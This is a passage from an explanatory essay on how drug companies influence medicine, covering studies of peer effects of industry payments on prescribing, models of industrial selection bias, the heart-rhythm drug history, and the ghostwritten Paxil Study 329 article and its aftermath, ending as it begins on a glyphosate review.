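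*Influence of peer networks on physician adoption of new drugs* (Donohue, Guclu and colleagues, 2018) examined the adoption of three new drugs by almost 12,000 physicians in Pennsylvania. When adoption rose by 10 percentage points among the doctors who shared patients with a physician, that physician's own adoption rose by 5.9% to 8.3%, depending on the drug. Because physicians also influence their colleagues, the researchers predicted the colleagues' adoption from traits such as their age and sex, which should not directly affect what the physician prescribes. A statistical check cast some doubt on this method for one of the three drugs. The researchers also had no data on promotion, so the study can't show how much influence a company could buy.

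### Doctors who led cancer trials

Agha and Molitor (2015), in *The Local Influence of Pioneer Investigators on Technology Adoption*, asked whether a new cancer drug spread faster around the doctors who had led its pivotal trial. They identified who had written the papers on the pivotal trials for 21 drugs approved between 1998 and 2007. They then looked at 1.4 million episodes of cancer care, each covering one patient's care in one calendar year, in the records of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people.

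Trial leaders tend to work at large academic centres, where doctors may be quick to use any new drug, so comparing regions with and without an author would not be enough. Agha and Molitor studied many drugs whose authors worked in different places. This let them compare each region's use of a drug with its use of other new drugs for similar cancers, and with the use of the same drug elsewhere. For example, four trials had first authors in Houston, and two had first authors in Durham, North Carolina. If Houston's doctors simply like new drugs, they should also be quick to use the ones whose trials were led from Durham.

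In the first two years after approval, patients treated in the first author's region were 4.0 percentage points more likely to receive the drug. Regions with a first author for another drug in the study used new drugs in 11.1% of cases on average, so this was an increase of about 36%. The gap closed within four years, mainly because other regions caught up. If the first author's region had just had more suitable patients, the difference would probably have lasted.

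A first author's presence raised use most in regions that were usually slow to adopt new drugs. The increase was 6.2 points in a region one standard deviation slower than average, but only 1.9 points in a region one standard deviation faster. Neighbouring regions showed no clear increase.

Some patients may have travelled to the first author's region to get the new drug, which would raise its use there even if local doctors had not changed their habits. The share of patients in the region who lived elsewhere rose by 3.3 points, although this result was only marginally significant. To check whether travel explained the difference, Agha and Molitor estimated the effect based on where patients lived rather than where they went for treatment. Doctors in the first author's region were still 2.9 points more likely to prescribe the drug, so travel explains less than a third of the original difference.

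Patients who stayed on the drug after the trial don't explain the result either. By a generous estimate, about three such patients per drug would appear in the data for the first author's region, where the average was 388 patients. The result was also nearly the same among patients who had received no cancer treatment in the previous year.

### Fame, knowledge and money

In these trials, first authors had more influence than their coauthors. Patients in the coauthors' practice groups were 2.8 percentage points more likely to get the drug, but there was no sign of an increase among other doctors nearby. First authors seemed to have a wider reach, with increases of about 4.2 percentage points both inside and outside their groups. But the increase outside their groups was not significant under stricter statistical tests, so it is uncertain how far their influence went.

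Agha and Molitor also ranked each trial's authors by how often other researchers had cited their earlier work. New drug use was about 2.3 points higher in the most cited authors' regions than in their co-authors' regions. When the analysis included both citations and author position, only first authorship remained clearly significant. Many first authors were also the most cited, so the two are hard to separate.

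It is also unclear why first authors had more influence. They are usually senior doctors who led the trial, so they may know more about side effects and which patients benefit, and colleagues may listen to them because they are famous. A guest author has the fame but not necessarily the knowledge, and this study can't show whether fame alone would have been enough to influence colleagues.

Money is another possible explanation. In the nine trials that disclosed authors' financial ties, 67% of first authors had a tie to the drug's maker, compared with 52% of all authors who were practising doctors. Agha and Molitor thought this difference too small to explain the first authors' much larger influence. But the disclosures didn't include amounts, so the companies may have paid first authors far more or organised more promotion around them.

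Agha and Molitor found no significant increase in the use of drugs for cancers that the FDA had not approved them to treat. Such use might have risen if first authors had simply made a drug better known. But it was rare, at 0.37% of patients in regions that ever had an author, and the data could not rule out an increase of 0.16 percentage points, or more than 40%.

### Did patients live longer?

Influence can help patients if it brings them a better drug sooner. Agha and Molitor began by comparing deaths in the first authors' regions with deaths elsewhere, but the result was too imprecise to be useful. One-year mortality in the first authors' regions could have been from 2.6 percentage points lower to 1.3 points higher.

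They then compared regions that were generally quick to adopt new cancer drugs with those that were slow. After a new drug arrived, about 3 more patients in every 100 received it in the fast regions. Mortality within 18 months also fell by 1.5 percentage points more in those regions. This suggests that faster adoption can help patients and that not every increase in prescribing is harmful.

But the improvement is suspiciously large. If the drug alone were responsible, giving it to 3 more patients would have prevented 1.5 deaths, even though only about 36% of patients died within 18 months. Agha and Molitor think doctors in the fast regions probably also chose patients better, got the dose right more often or managed side effects better. If so, promotion that raises use without teaching doctors these skills might save far fewer lives. The study also compares fast regions with slow ones, so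 it doesn't show that the trial authors themselves saved lives.

### Paying one doctor to reach another

Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, studied payments directly, focusing on Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, three new anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots). These cost more than $500 a month, many times the price of the older drug warfarin, but patients taking them did not need regular blood tests.

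Under a US disclosure law, companies reported $103 million in payments to doctors for these three drugs from 2014 to 2016. For each drug, roughly a third of primary care doctors and cardiologists received food and drink from sales representatives, with a median value of $13. Fewer than 1% received fees for speaking, consulting or similar services, but these fees averaged over $2,200 and made up about two-thirds of the money.

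Agha and Zeltzer counted two doctors as peers if they had treated at least 11 of the same Medicare patients in 2013. They looked at how a doctor's prescribing changed after a peer received a fee. A company may pay a doctor whose prescribing is about to rise, but it is less likely to time the payment around the prescribing of that doctor's peers.

| What happened | Extra patients on the drug per quarter, in the sample | Increase |
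|---|---|---|
| The doctor received a speaking or consulting fee | 0.37 | 6% |
| The doctor received food or drink | 0.06 | 5% |
| A peer received a speaking or consulting fee | 0.02 | 1.8% |

The last row shows the peer spillover, the change in a doctor's prescribing after a colleague receives a payment. It was larger among doctors who shared more patients, which fits the idea that they noticed what their colleague prescribed. The result barely changed when the researchers accounted for local trends in each drug's use, which should capture influences such as regional advertising and conferences.

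There are two reasons for caution. Prescribing was already rising before the first payment, among both paid doctors and their peers. Agha and Zeltzer subtracted this trend and found that growth sped up after the payment, but use of a new drug can speed up without any payment. The peer effect may also include prescriptions that a paid cardiologist had started and a primary care doctor renewed. The company still gains a sale from these renewals, but the paid doctor may not have changed the colleague's mind. Prescriptions also rose for patients who had not taken any anticoagulant in the past year, so renewals don't explain the whole effect.

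### How small effects add up

In numbers of patients, the effect on each peer was about one twentieth of the effect on the paid doctor. (The percentages in the table are closer together because paid doctors prescribed much more of the drug to begin with.)

Suppose a fee leads a doctor to prescribe the drug to 20 more patients. If each of the doctor's 60 peers prescribes it to one more patient, the peers add 60 patients, which is three times the direct effect.

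This assumes that 60 is the right number of peers and that the average effect applies to all of them, though some will respond more than others. It also assumes that the effects simply add up, even when a peer has several paid colleagues. It counts only direct peers, although Agha and Zeltzer found signs that influence also reached the peers of peers.

In a calculation that used an average of 62 peers per doctor, a doctor who received $3,000 in fees in a quarter generated about $1,600 in extra sales through their own prescriptions and another $5,300 through peers. The companies seem to have understood the influence of peers, since the doctors they paid tended to have the most peers.

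Payments of all kinds raised prescriptions of the three drugs by 23% across the whole market over three years, and peers of the paid doctors contributed about a quarter of the increase. Agha and Zeltzer (2022) report the same figures in the published version. By the end of 2016, the payments had increased annual spending on the drugs from an estimated $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion.

Peers added three times as much as the paid doctor only when the payment was a large fee, and there were about 30,000 of those. Companies also provided food or educational materials about 1.8 million times, and much of the 23% increase came from the doctors who received them. That is why peers account for only a quarter of the increase. Opinion leaders were an important part of the marketing, but lunches increased prescribing of these drugs more.

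Such estimates depend heavily on the method. Agha and Zeltzer cite research with a similar design that found a 4% increase per payment, close to their own figure for food. Another team compared hospitals that banned promotional meals with hospitals that didn't, and estimated that payments raised prescribing of cholesterol-lowering statins by 73%. The gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks, because the second covers a doctor's whole relationship with a company rather than a single payment.

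### Were the extra prescriptions appropriate?

Companies argue that doctors learn about new drugs through contact with industry. If so, payments should help doctors choose the right patients for those drugs. Agha and Zeltzer tested this for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Anticoagulants reduce the risk of stroke but can cause serious bleeding, and doctors use scoring systems to weigh the two risks.

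The researchers found no evidence that payments brought prescribing closer to the guidelines. After receiving food or drink, doctors prescribed anticoagulants to 1.7% more patients at high risk of bleeding and 1.7% more at low risk. After a peer received a fee, prescribing to high-risk patients rose by an estimated 0.6%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Some of the extra prescriptions may still have helped patients, since research cited by Agha and Zeltzer shows that only about half of those who meet the guidelines for an anticoagulant take one. Medicare records also don't contain every risk factor a doctor would consider. But if the payments were mainly educational, you would expect at least some shift towards the patients most likely to benefit, and Agha and Zeltzer didn't find one.

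### The neurologists

*Industry payments to US neurologists related to multiple sclerosis drugs and prescribing* (2025) examined a larger set of payments. According to BMJ Group, it covered 7,401 neurologists who prescribed multiple sclerosis drugs between 2015 and 2019. Companies paid 78.5% of them a total of $163.6 million, and 10% of the recipients received 95% of the money.

Neurologists who received money from a company were 13% more likely to prescribe its drugs than those who did not. The difference was 10% for payments of $50 and 50% for payments of $5,000. It also grew with time, from 12% after one year of payments to 78% after five years in a row. Among types of payment, those for services such as speaking had the strongest link, at 53%.

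This pattern could arise because larger payments had a larger effect, or because companies paid more, and for longer, to doctors who already preferred their drugs. The study doesn't show how much of the difference existed before the payments and how much came after. It also covered only the payments neurologists themselves received, so it doesn't show whether they influenced their colleagues.

### The missing study of ghostwriting

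None of these studies measured the separate effect of a ghostwritten paper. Agha and Molitor studied doctors who led trials, regardless of who drafted the reports, and Agha and Zeltzer studied payments. A company's opinion leader may sign a ghostwritten review, give talks about the same drug and prescribe it to patients they share with colleagues. Even a convincing estimate of that person's total influence would not show how much came from the review.

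Comparing regions wouldn't help much either, because an article in a national journal reaches doctors in Houston and Durham at the same time. If it raised prescribing equally everywhere, a comparison between regions wouldn't show the increase. Agha and Molitor could detect an author's local influence, but not the published paper's nationwide influence.

An experiment could have measured how Wyeth's breast-health supplement affected prescribing. The journal that mailed it could have sent it to a random half of the physicians first and to the rest six months later, so that researchers could compare what the two groups prescribed during those six months. To measure the effect of the hidden authorship, they would also have needed a version that disclosed who wrote the articles and who paid for them.

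## Can a company bias a field without corrupting any researcher?

In principle, a company can bias a field without corrupting any researcher. When researchers honestly disagree about how to test a drug, the company can pay for more work by those whose methods make the drug look good. It doesn't have to change anyone's mind or ask anyone to misreport a result. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*.

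### A small example

Suppose 100 researchers study a heart drug that steadies the heartbeat but doesn't help patients live longer. Ten of them judge the drug by its effect on heartbeat, and the other ninety judge it by its effect on survival. Each researcher publishes one study a year, so 10% of the studies favour the drug.

The company then gives the ten enough money for each to publish six studies a year. They now produce 60 of the field's 150 studies, or 40%. Every result is accurate, and nobody has switched methods.

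The effect grows if newcomers learn their methods from whoever publishes most. Suppose ten randomly chosen researchers leave each year, and a newcomer's chance of adopting a method equals that method's share of the year's studies. In the first year, on average, one user of the favourable method leaves and four newcomers adopt it. The company funds these newcomers on the same terms as the original ten users.

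| | Researchers using the favourable method | Share of studies favouring the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 10 | 10% |
| When the funding starts | 10 | 40% |
| After 1 year | 13 | 47% |
| After 5 years | 28 | 70% |
| After 10 years | 49 | 85% |

If the company had spread the same money evenly over all 100 researchers, the favourable share would on average have stayed at 10%.

Sixty studies showing that a drug steadies the heartbeat provide no more evidence about survival than six do. They mislead only readers who count studies or who assume that a steadier heartbeat means a longer life. Many cardiologists made that assumption in the 1980s.

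### The heart-rhythm drugs

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats, which are a warning sign for sudden death. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular beats could save lives. But he warned that the available drugs sometimes made the rhythm worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether people survived.

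Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle were more enthusiastic about the drugs. They measured whether a drug suppressed the extra beats, which took days or weeks. Measuring survival took years and cost far more. A quick measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about is called a surrogate endpoint.

Drug companies looking for academic partners went to researchers like these two. Manufacturers organised a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting cardiac deaths would be "unreasonably expensive", another opposed using Lown's system for grading patients' risk, and Morganroth explained how to analyse heartbeat data. Researchers with other views attended but did not present. Leefmann (2021) reports in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* that the FDA accepted the surrogate endpoint,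 although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit. By the middle of the decade, researchers without company money were using the same endpoint.

Winkle then found a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously. The companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and became one of the field's most influential figures. Holman and Bruner point out that he recommended the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry.

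A US government-funded trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), finally measured deaths. Its doctors first gave each patient one of three drugs, then compared drug with placebo only in patients whose extra beats the drug had suppressed, so by the surrogate measure treatment had already succeeded in everyone compared. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial early. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 of 755 against 26 of 743.

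Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed in ordinary use. Holman and Bruner repeat an estimate of tens or even hundreds of thousands from Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) tested Moore's claim in *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide and encainide* by comparing drug sales with national death rates from coronary disease. Deaths fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no rise when the two drugs came out, and the data ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year. But total sales of this class of drugs did not grow when the new ones arrived. If older drugs in the class were equally dangerous, replacing them would have left the death rate unchanged, and the comparison would have missed the harm. Anderson and Pratt had tested such drugs in the 1980s, so they had some stake in the answer.

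The case involved more than selection. Leefmann, drawing on Holman's fuller history, describes companies publishing the same study several times, paying friendly researchers to teach seminars and running trials mainly to get cardiologists used to the drugs. Holman also reports that Morganroth used his position as chair to prevent critical discussion. The philosopher Jeremy Howick argues instead that the problem was that doctors trusted a plausible story about how the heart works rather than waiting for a trial that counted deaths. That explains why the measure was persuasive, but not why its supporters had so much more money than its critics.

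Money may also have affected Morganroth's judgement. He kept his methods, while Winkle changed his after seeing new evidence and lost his contracts as a result. A researcher who watched that happen might have found reasons not to look at such evidence. However, many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs' dangers, which would be surprising if companies had corrupted them.

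### Holman and Bruner's simulation

Because real researchers might be biased without knowing it, Holman and Bruner built a computer model of researchers whom money cannot influence. It has 20 of them. They compare no treatment, which truly succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. The simulation then works like this:

1. Each researcher gets a personal success rate for each option, drawn at random around the true one. The differences represent different ways of measuring success, and some of them make the drug look better than no treatment.
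2. In each round, researchers run 50 to 100 trials of whichever option they think is better. They update their beliefs from their own results and those of colleagues in their network.
3. The company pays for extra trials, 20 or 100 a round, by anyone whose method puts the drug's success rate more than 3 percentage points above the true 45%.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement arrives with random beliefs but copies the method of an existing researcher, and copies productive researchers more often.

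The chance that a newcomer copies a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of all trials. Someone who runs 75 trials and gets money for 100 more is therefore over twice as likely to train the newcomer as an unfunded colleague who runs 75.

Researchers update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence:

new belief = old belief × (probability of the results if the belief is true ÷ overall probability of the results)

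They apply the rule without any favouritism towards the company. But they take their colleagues' successes at face value, whichever method produced them.

As methods became more varied, the simulated field became less likely to settle on the right answer, even with no company involved. Company funding made this worse, and the effect grew with the amount of funding. When everyone used the same method, the company had nobody to select, and the bias disappeared.

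Public funding could also make matters worse. In one version, a public agency funded any researcher who ran at least 75 trials a round. A researcher who ran 60 would not have qualified, but 20 more trials paid for by the company raised the total to 80, so the agency funded that researcher. The field did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in deciding whom to support.

### Choosing which results to share

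A company may not need to fund any research to bias a field. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models "selective sharing", in which a company passes on genuine studies by independent scientists, but only the ones that suit it. In 1954 the tobacco industry sent a pamphlet of this kind to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. A drug company does much the same if its sales representatives hand out reprints of only the favourable trials.

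In the model, scientists test a new treatment, B, which is slightly better than the familiar treatment, A. Policymakers do no research and start out doubting B, but hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends the policymakers only those in which B did badly.

A has a known success rate of 50%. If everyone knows that B's rate is either 55% or 45%, Bayes's rule reduces to a short formula:

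new odds that B is better = old odds × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(successes − failures)

So only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. A policymaker who gives B a 25% chance of being better will raise that to 33% after hearing of a study with six successes and four failures.

Suppose 20 scientists each treat ten patients with B, and a policymaker hears from half of them. On average, those ten scientists will report a total of 10 more successes than failures. By chance, about a quarter of ten-patient studies will show more failures than successes. The propagandist can collect about five such studies from the 20 scientists and pass them to the policymaker. Together they contain about 16 more failures than successes, which more than offsets the 10 extra successes, so the policymaker moves towards the wrong answer. The scientists see unfiltered results, so they can meanwhile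 settle on the right answer.

Larger studies would protect the policymaker. With 100 patients in each study, the ten scientists would report about 100 more successes than failures, while the studies the propagandist could forward would still show only about 16 more failures than successes.

The simulations gave broadly the same results. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when B was much better than A, and when studies were large. Adding scientists to the field did not generally help if each policymaker still listened to the same number, because the propagandist then had more unlucky studies to choose from.

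The model exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a policymaker who hears about the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist counts it twice. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist lost some influence, especially over policymakers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern remained.

They also modelled a company that runs its own trials honestly but publishes only those with results that suit it, as Parke-Davis planned to do with gabapentin for migraine. The company does best by splitting its patients into studies that are as small as possible. If it had 1,000 patients and wanted B to look bad, it could in theory run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed. A single trial of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour B, leaving the company with no result it wanted to publish.

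Sharing other people's results is often the better tactic in a large field with small studies. It is cheaper, and readers can't dismiss the research as company-funded. It also works well with industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose methods favour its drug. The company can then send doctors the studies with the most favourable results.

### Are the models too simple?

The model has twenty simulated researchers choosing between two options, which is far simpler than cardiology research. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model can't show what happened in a real case. They argue that theirs shows what such tactics could do on their own, which the historical record can't show because the tobacco industry was also making political donations and selling a product that many doctors and legislators used.

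In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) make the more specific complaint that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows exactly how much each researcher's method favours the drug, which no real company could know. They suspected that this knowledge was producing the result.

So Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto built a version in which the company has to learn which scientists to fund. It funds some of 100 scientists and becomes more likely to fund those whose findings were favourable. Half of its choices are random, so that it keeps trying new people. The scientists count the studies for and against. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the company could still disrupt the field's agreement on the truth, and when methods varied a great deal, it could push the field to the opposite conclusion.

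This answers their objection but introduces another simplification. In their model, only funded scientists produce results, so the company's critics do no research when it is the sole funder, whereas critics in Holman and Bruner's model keep working at their normal rate.

All these models also assume that the company's preferred answer is wrong. Holman and Bruner, for example, assume that the drug is worse than no treatment, so their simulations can't show how often selection misleads a real field. If the company favoured the accurate method, the same process would spread the truth faster.

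### Good reasons for the funding

Companies can reasonably reply that they fund researchers for their ability. If ability were unrelated to choice of method, this would not bias the field. In the example of 100 researchers, a company that chose the ten best would pick, on average, only one who used the favourable method, and the share of favourable studies would stay near 10%.

But a sensible reason for choosing a researcher can depend on the method they use. Testing whether a drug suppressed extra heartbeats was quicker and cheaper than counting deaths, so a company that only wanted to save time and money could have favoured the same researchers as one that wanted to mislead, with the same effect on the field.

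Even good research can bias a field. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, who had convincingly shown that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was true and important, but it also helped cigarette makers argue that something other than smoking was to blame for the disease. Freeborn and O'Connor (2025) analyse this tactic in *Industrial Distraction*, in which industry pays for accurate and often high-quality research that draws attention away from its own product.

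### Can critics find money elsewhere?

Critics of the heart-rhythm drugs did get money elsewhere. The government funded CAST, which reported in 1989, three years after flecainide came on the market and two years after encainide did. Sales of that group of drugs then fell by 75%. This is the best evidence against the gloomier reading of the models, because one large trial with the right endpoint outweighed years of company-funded studies. But many patients had already taken the drugs by the time CAST reported.

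In the simulations, outside money helped or hurt depending on how the funder chose scientists. An agency that rewarded productivity reinforced the company's choices. In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's model, a second funder that picked scientists at random partly counteracted the company, which could then prevail only if scientists' methods were more varied. They suggest exploring lotteries for research grants, and note that most actual lottery proposals would include only applications that had passed a quality check. Holman and Bruner's alternative, ignoring company-funded work, requires the agency to know which work companies funded, and authors' disclosures are often unreliable.

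Rival companies may also pay for opposing research. Freeborn told Northeastern University's news service that Coca-Cola had supported research into lifestyle as a cause of obesity, while Britain's butter and egg producers supported research blaming sugar. Freeborn thought the public ended up confused rather than better informed. Competition would have helped even less with the heart-rhythm drugs, because the companies selling them all gained from the same surrogate endpoint.

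### What data would test it

Industrial selection depends on four assumptions. Researchers' methods must differ in ways that change the answer, and the company must be able to tell, at least roughly, whose methods favor it. The company's money must increase the amount of research, not just replace other grants. And other researchers must be swayed by the amount of research, either by copying productive colleagues or by failing to allow for differences in method.

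Reviews of many trials have found that company-funded trials are more likely to favour the sponsor, even though their methods score as well as or better than those of independent trials. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would hiding unfavourable trials or comparing a drug with too low a dose of its competitor.

A better test would track individual researchers over time. If companies only select researchers, the people they fund should already have been using favourable methods and should keep using them, but publish more. If payments change researchers' views, their methods or conclusions should shift after the first payment. Janssen's opioid files could be a starting point, because its staff sorted doctors into advocates, neutrals and opponents. Someone could check what each group published before and after Janssen's first payment, and compare it with the work of equally productive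 researchers who never took the company's money.

To test the copying assumption, researchers would need to trace funded academics' former students and see whether they used those academics' endpoints more often than other newcomers did. Testing for selective sharing is simpler, because researchers would only need to compare the studies whose reprints a company bought with all published trials of the drug.

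## What happened to ghostwritten papers once they were exposed?

Journals don't always retract ghostwritten papers after they are exposed. In 2001 a psychiatry journal published the results of Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. A hired writer had drafted the article for the manufacturer, which later pleaded guilty to promoting the drug with false statements about its safety in children. The journal still hasn't retracted the article. In 2025 another journal did retract a review of the weedkiller glyphosate because the manufacturer's staff appeared to have helped write it, although nobody had shown that its conclusion was wrong.

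### How Study 329 failed

SmithKline Beecham, which became GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, sold paroxetine as Paxil in the United States. Between 1994 and 1997, Study 329 enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression. They received paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo.

The researchers had named two primary outcomes, the results that decide whether a trial has succeeded. Both used the Hamilton scale, which measures symptoms of depression. One was the average change in score, and the other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell below 8 or by half. Paroxetine did not differ significantly from placebo on either outcome, as Jon Jureidini and a colleague pointed out in a 2003 letter to the journal, quoted in 1 Boring Old Man's *the lesson of Study 329*.

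The article nevertheless called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective", based on four other measures on which the drug beat placebo. Murgatroyd (2025), in *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, alleges that none of the four was in the original protocol and that two appeared only after the researchers had learned which patients were taking which pill. Murgatroyd is a lawyer who represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil. His complaint presents one side of a lawsuit, though much of it quotes company files and sworn testimony.

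The timing matters because even if a drug does nothing, about one comparison in 20 will look statistically significant by chance. Researchers who can add measures after seeing the results can pick the ones that look significant.

Nine of the article's authors gave a different account in a 2015 letter, which Healy (2015) reproduced with a reply in *Study 329*. They wrote that the academics, not the company, had added the measures before anyone knew which treatment each patient was taking. By then, they said, specialists had realised that the Hamilton scale worked poorly in young patients. That is a respectable reason for adding a measure, but Healy and other researchers had repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of how the change came about, and GSK had not provided any. Even on the authors' account, the drug failed both of the tests they had originally set for it, which a doctor who read only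 the article's conclusion would not have known.

### The memo and the hired writer

In a 1998 memo, company staff discussed what to do with the results of Study 329. They wrote that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work, because this would "undermine the profile of paroxetine". They wanted to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" to limit the commercial damage. A second trial in young patients, Study 377, had also failed that year. Healy describes the memo as a plan to publish the good parts of Study 329.

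That spring, the company hired Scientific Therapeutics Information, apparently the same New Jersey firm that drafted the Vioxx paper in *JAMA*. Sally Laden, an employee of the firm, turned the company's final report on the trial into a journal article. She sent the first draft to James McCafferty at SmithKline Beecham and to Martin Keller, Brown University's chief of psychiatry, who was to be the lead author. According to Murgatroyd, Keller wrote to Laden that the main authors had only minor changes to the third draft. Laden and McCafferty then made most of the revisions the journal's referees required.

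The published article listed 20 academics and two company employees as authors. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* notes that the article thanked Laden for "editorial assistance". Murgatroyd alleges that at least ten of the academics made no comments on the text. The second author, Neal Ryan, testified that none of the academics had access to the raw data, although the article stated that all the authors did.

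The nine authors who wrote in 2015 denied that the article was ghostwritten. They said academics had designed the trial, the company had adopted their design almost unchanged, and the report was "authored mainly by the academic investigators with industry collaboration". Healy replied that thanking a writer in the small print is a fig leaf.

Keller and some of his colleagues may well have done enough to qualify as authors, like the outside researchers on Merck's Alzheimer's trial. But the article was still ghostwritten, because readers could not have known from "editorial assistance" that Laden had written the first draft.

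Keller also seems not to have known everything the company thought about the trial. After learning of the memo in February 2004, he emailed a GSK employee to ask, if GSK had considered the study negative in 1998, "why did we deem the study positive in 2001?" However, the results for both primary outcomes had been available to him before he signed the article.

### How the article was used

The *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* published the article in July 2001, although referees had noticed that the evidence that Paxil worked was weak. A third company trial had failed about six months earlier. In August the Paxil marketing team sent the article to all 2,000 of the drug's sales representatives, with a memo calling Paxil "truly a REMARKABLE product".

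An FDA officer who reviewed Study 329 in 2002 concluded that it "should be considered as a failed trial". *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) cites New York State figures showing that US doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents that year, all of them off-label. The Study 329 article can't account for all of these, since doctors also heard about the drug from conference talks and sales visits. In 2003 the FDA scientist Andrew Mosholder projected from trial data that paroxetine might be causing about 8,500 extra suicide attempts a year among adolescents.

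Other researchers also repeated the article's claims. By 2008, 153 articles had mentioned whether the drug worked in Study 329. Jureidini and Leemon McHenry judged that 68 of them repeated false claims and another 54 could leave readers thinking the trial had succeeded. They found neither problem in the remaining 31.

In 2015 Jureidini, Healy and colleagues published a reanalysis in the *BMJ*, using records that included about 77,000 pages of patient forms GSK had released after negotiation. According to Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?*, they found that neither drug was significantly better than placebo on any outcome named in advance, and that paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. They had the original forms for only 34% of participants, as *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*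 points out, but these showed that the original report had mostly labelled suicidal events "emotional lability".

### The company paid, but the article stayed

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK in June 2004 for misleading the public about Paxil's use in children. GSK settled in August. It paid the state $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its studies since December 2000 on its website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glaxo to Disclose All Drug Studies*. Murgatroyd cites an estimate that GSK made over $1 billion from adolescent patients in the three years after the article came out, which means the payment equaled, on average, less than three days' income from those patients.

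The federal case cost GSK far more. In July 2012 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $3 billion in total. The payment covered Paxil, the promotion of another antidepressant for weight loss, missing safety data on a diabetes drug, and alleged false price reporting, though people often describe it as a fine over Paxil alone. The criminal part was $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012). The government alleged that GSK had helped to prepare, publish and distribute a misleading journal article.

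The journal's editor, Andrés Martin, decided in July 2010 that no further action was necessary, after consulting the authors, clinical experts, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, which advises journals) and "a whole range of attorneys". Members of the academy that owns the journal were told about this inquiry at a 2014 meeting, but the minutes contain no specific findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug “ineffective and unsafe” for teens* (2015).

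Campaigners also asked Brown University to support a retraction. Brown declined in 2011, and they asked again after the GSK settlement. A Brown vice president told The Brown Daily Herald (2013) that the university had conducted a "thorough and impartial review" of Keller's role more than a decade earlier.

Keller's career does not seem to have suffered. The *Boston Globe* had reported in 1999 that he under-reported his financial ties to drug companies, but he was still Brown's chief of psychiatry when Study 329 appeared. He is now a professor emeritus there. Doshi found in 2015 that none of the 22 authors had been disciplined. Brown does not comment on individual personnel cases, so a private reprimand is possible, but the public record contains no penalty.

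### The lawsuit over the article

On 8 September 2025, Murgatroyd sued the academy and the journal's publisher, Elsevier, under a consumer protection law in Washington, DC. He had bought the article from the journal's website for $41.50 and argued that the sellers were deceiving the public. Three weeks later the journal attached an expression of concern, the first mark against the article in 24 years. Such a notice means that a paper is in doubt but has not been retracted.

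Jureidini and Murgatroyd think the lawsuit prompted the notice, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*. The timing supports this view, though the academy has not given its reasons. Doshi complained that the notice mentions "concerns" without specifying them.

Judge Robert Okun dismissed the case on 24 March 2026. He ruled that Murgatroyd lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, because Murgatroyd had not plausibly shown that a journal article is something people normally buy for personal, household or family use. The judge did not decide whether the article was misleading. Murgatroyd can file again with a different argument, and he told Retraction Watch that he was looking into it (*Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

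The journal promised to keep the expression of concern in place until its own review ended. It had apparently not announced an outcome by early December 2026, more than 14 months later.

Meanwhile, researchers kept citing the article, which went from 334 citations at the time of the reanalysis to 451 a decade later. Some of the 117 new citations will have been critical, but Jureidini says others still presented the trial in a positive light.

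### The glyphosate review

In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. They concluded that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, "does not pose a health risk to humans" under present and expected conditions of use. They thanked scientists at Monsanto for "significant contributions" to parts of the work and for "scientific support", but listed none of them as authors.

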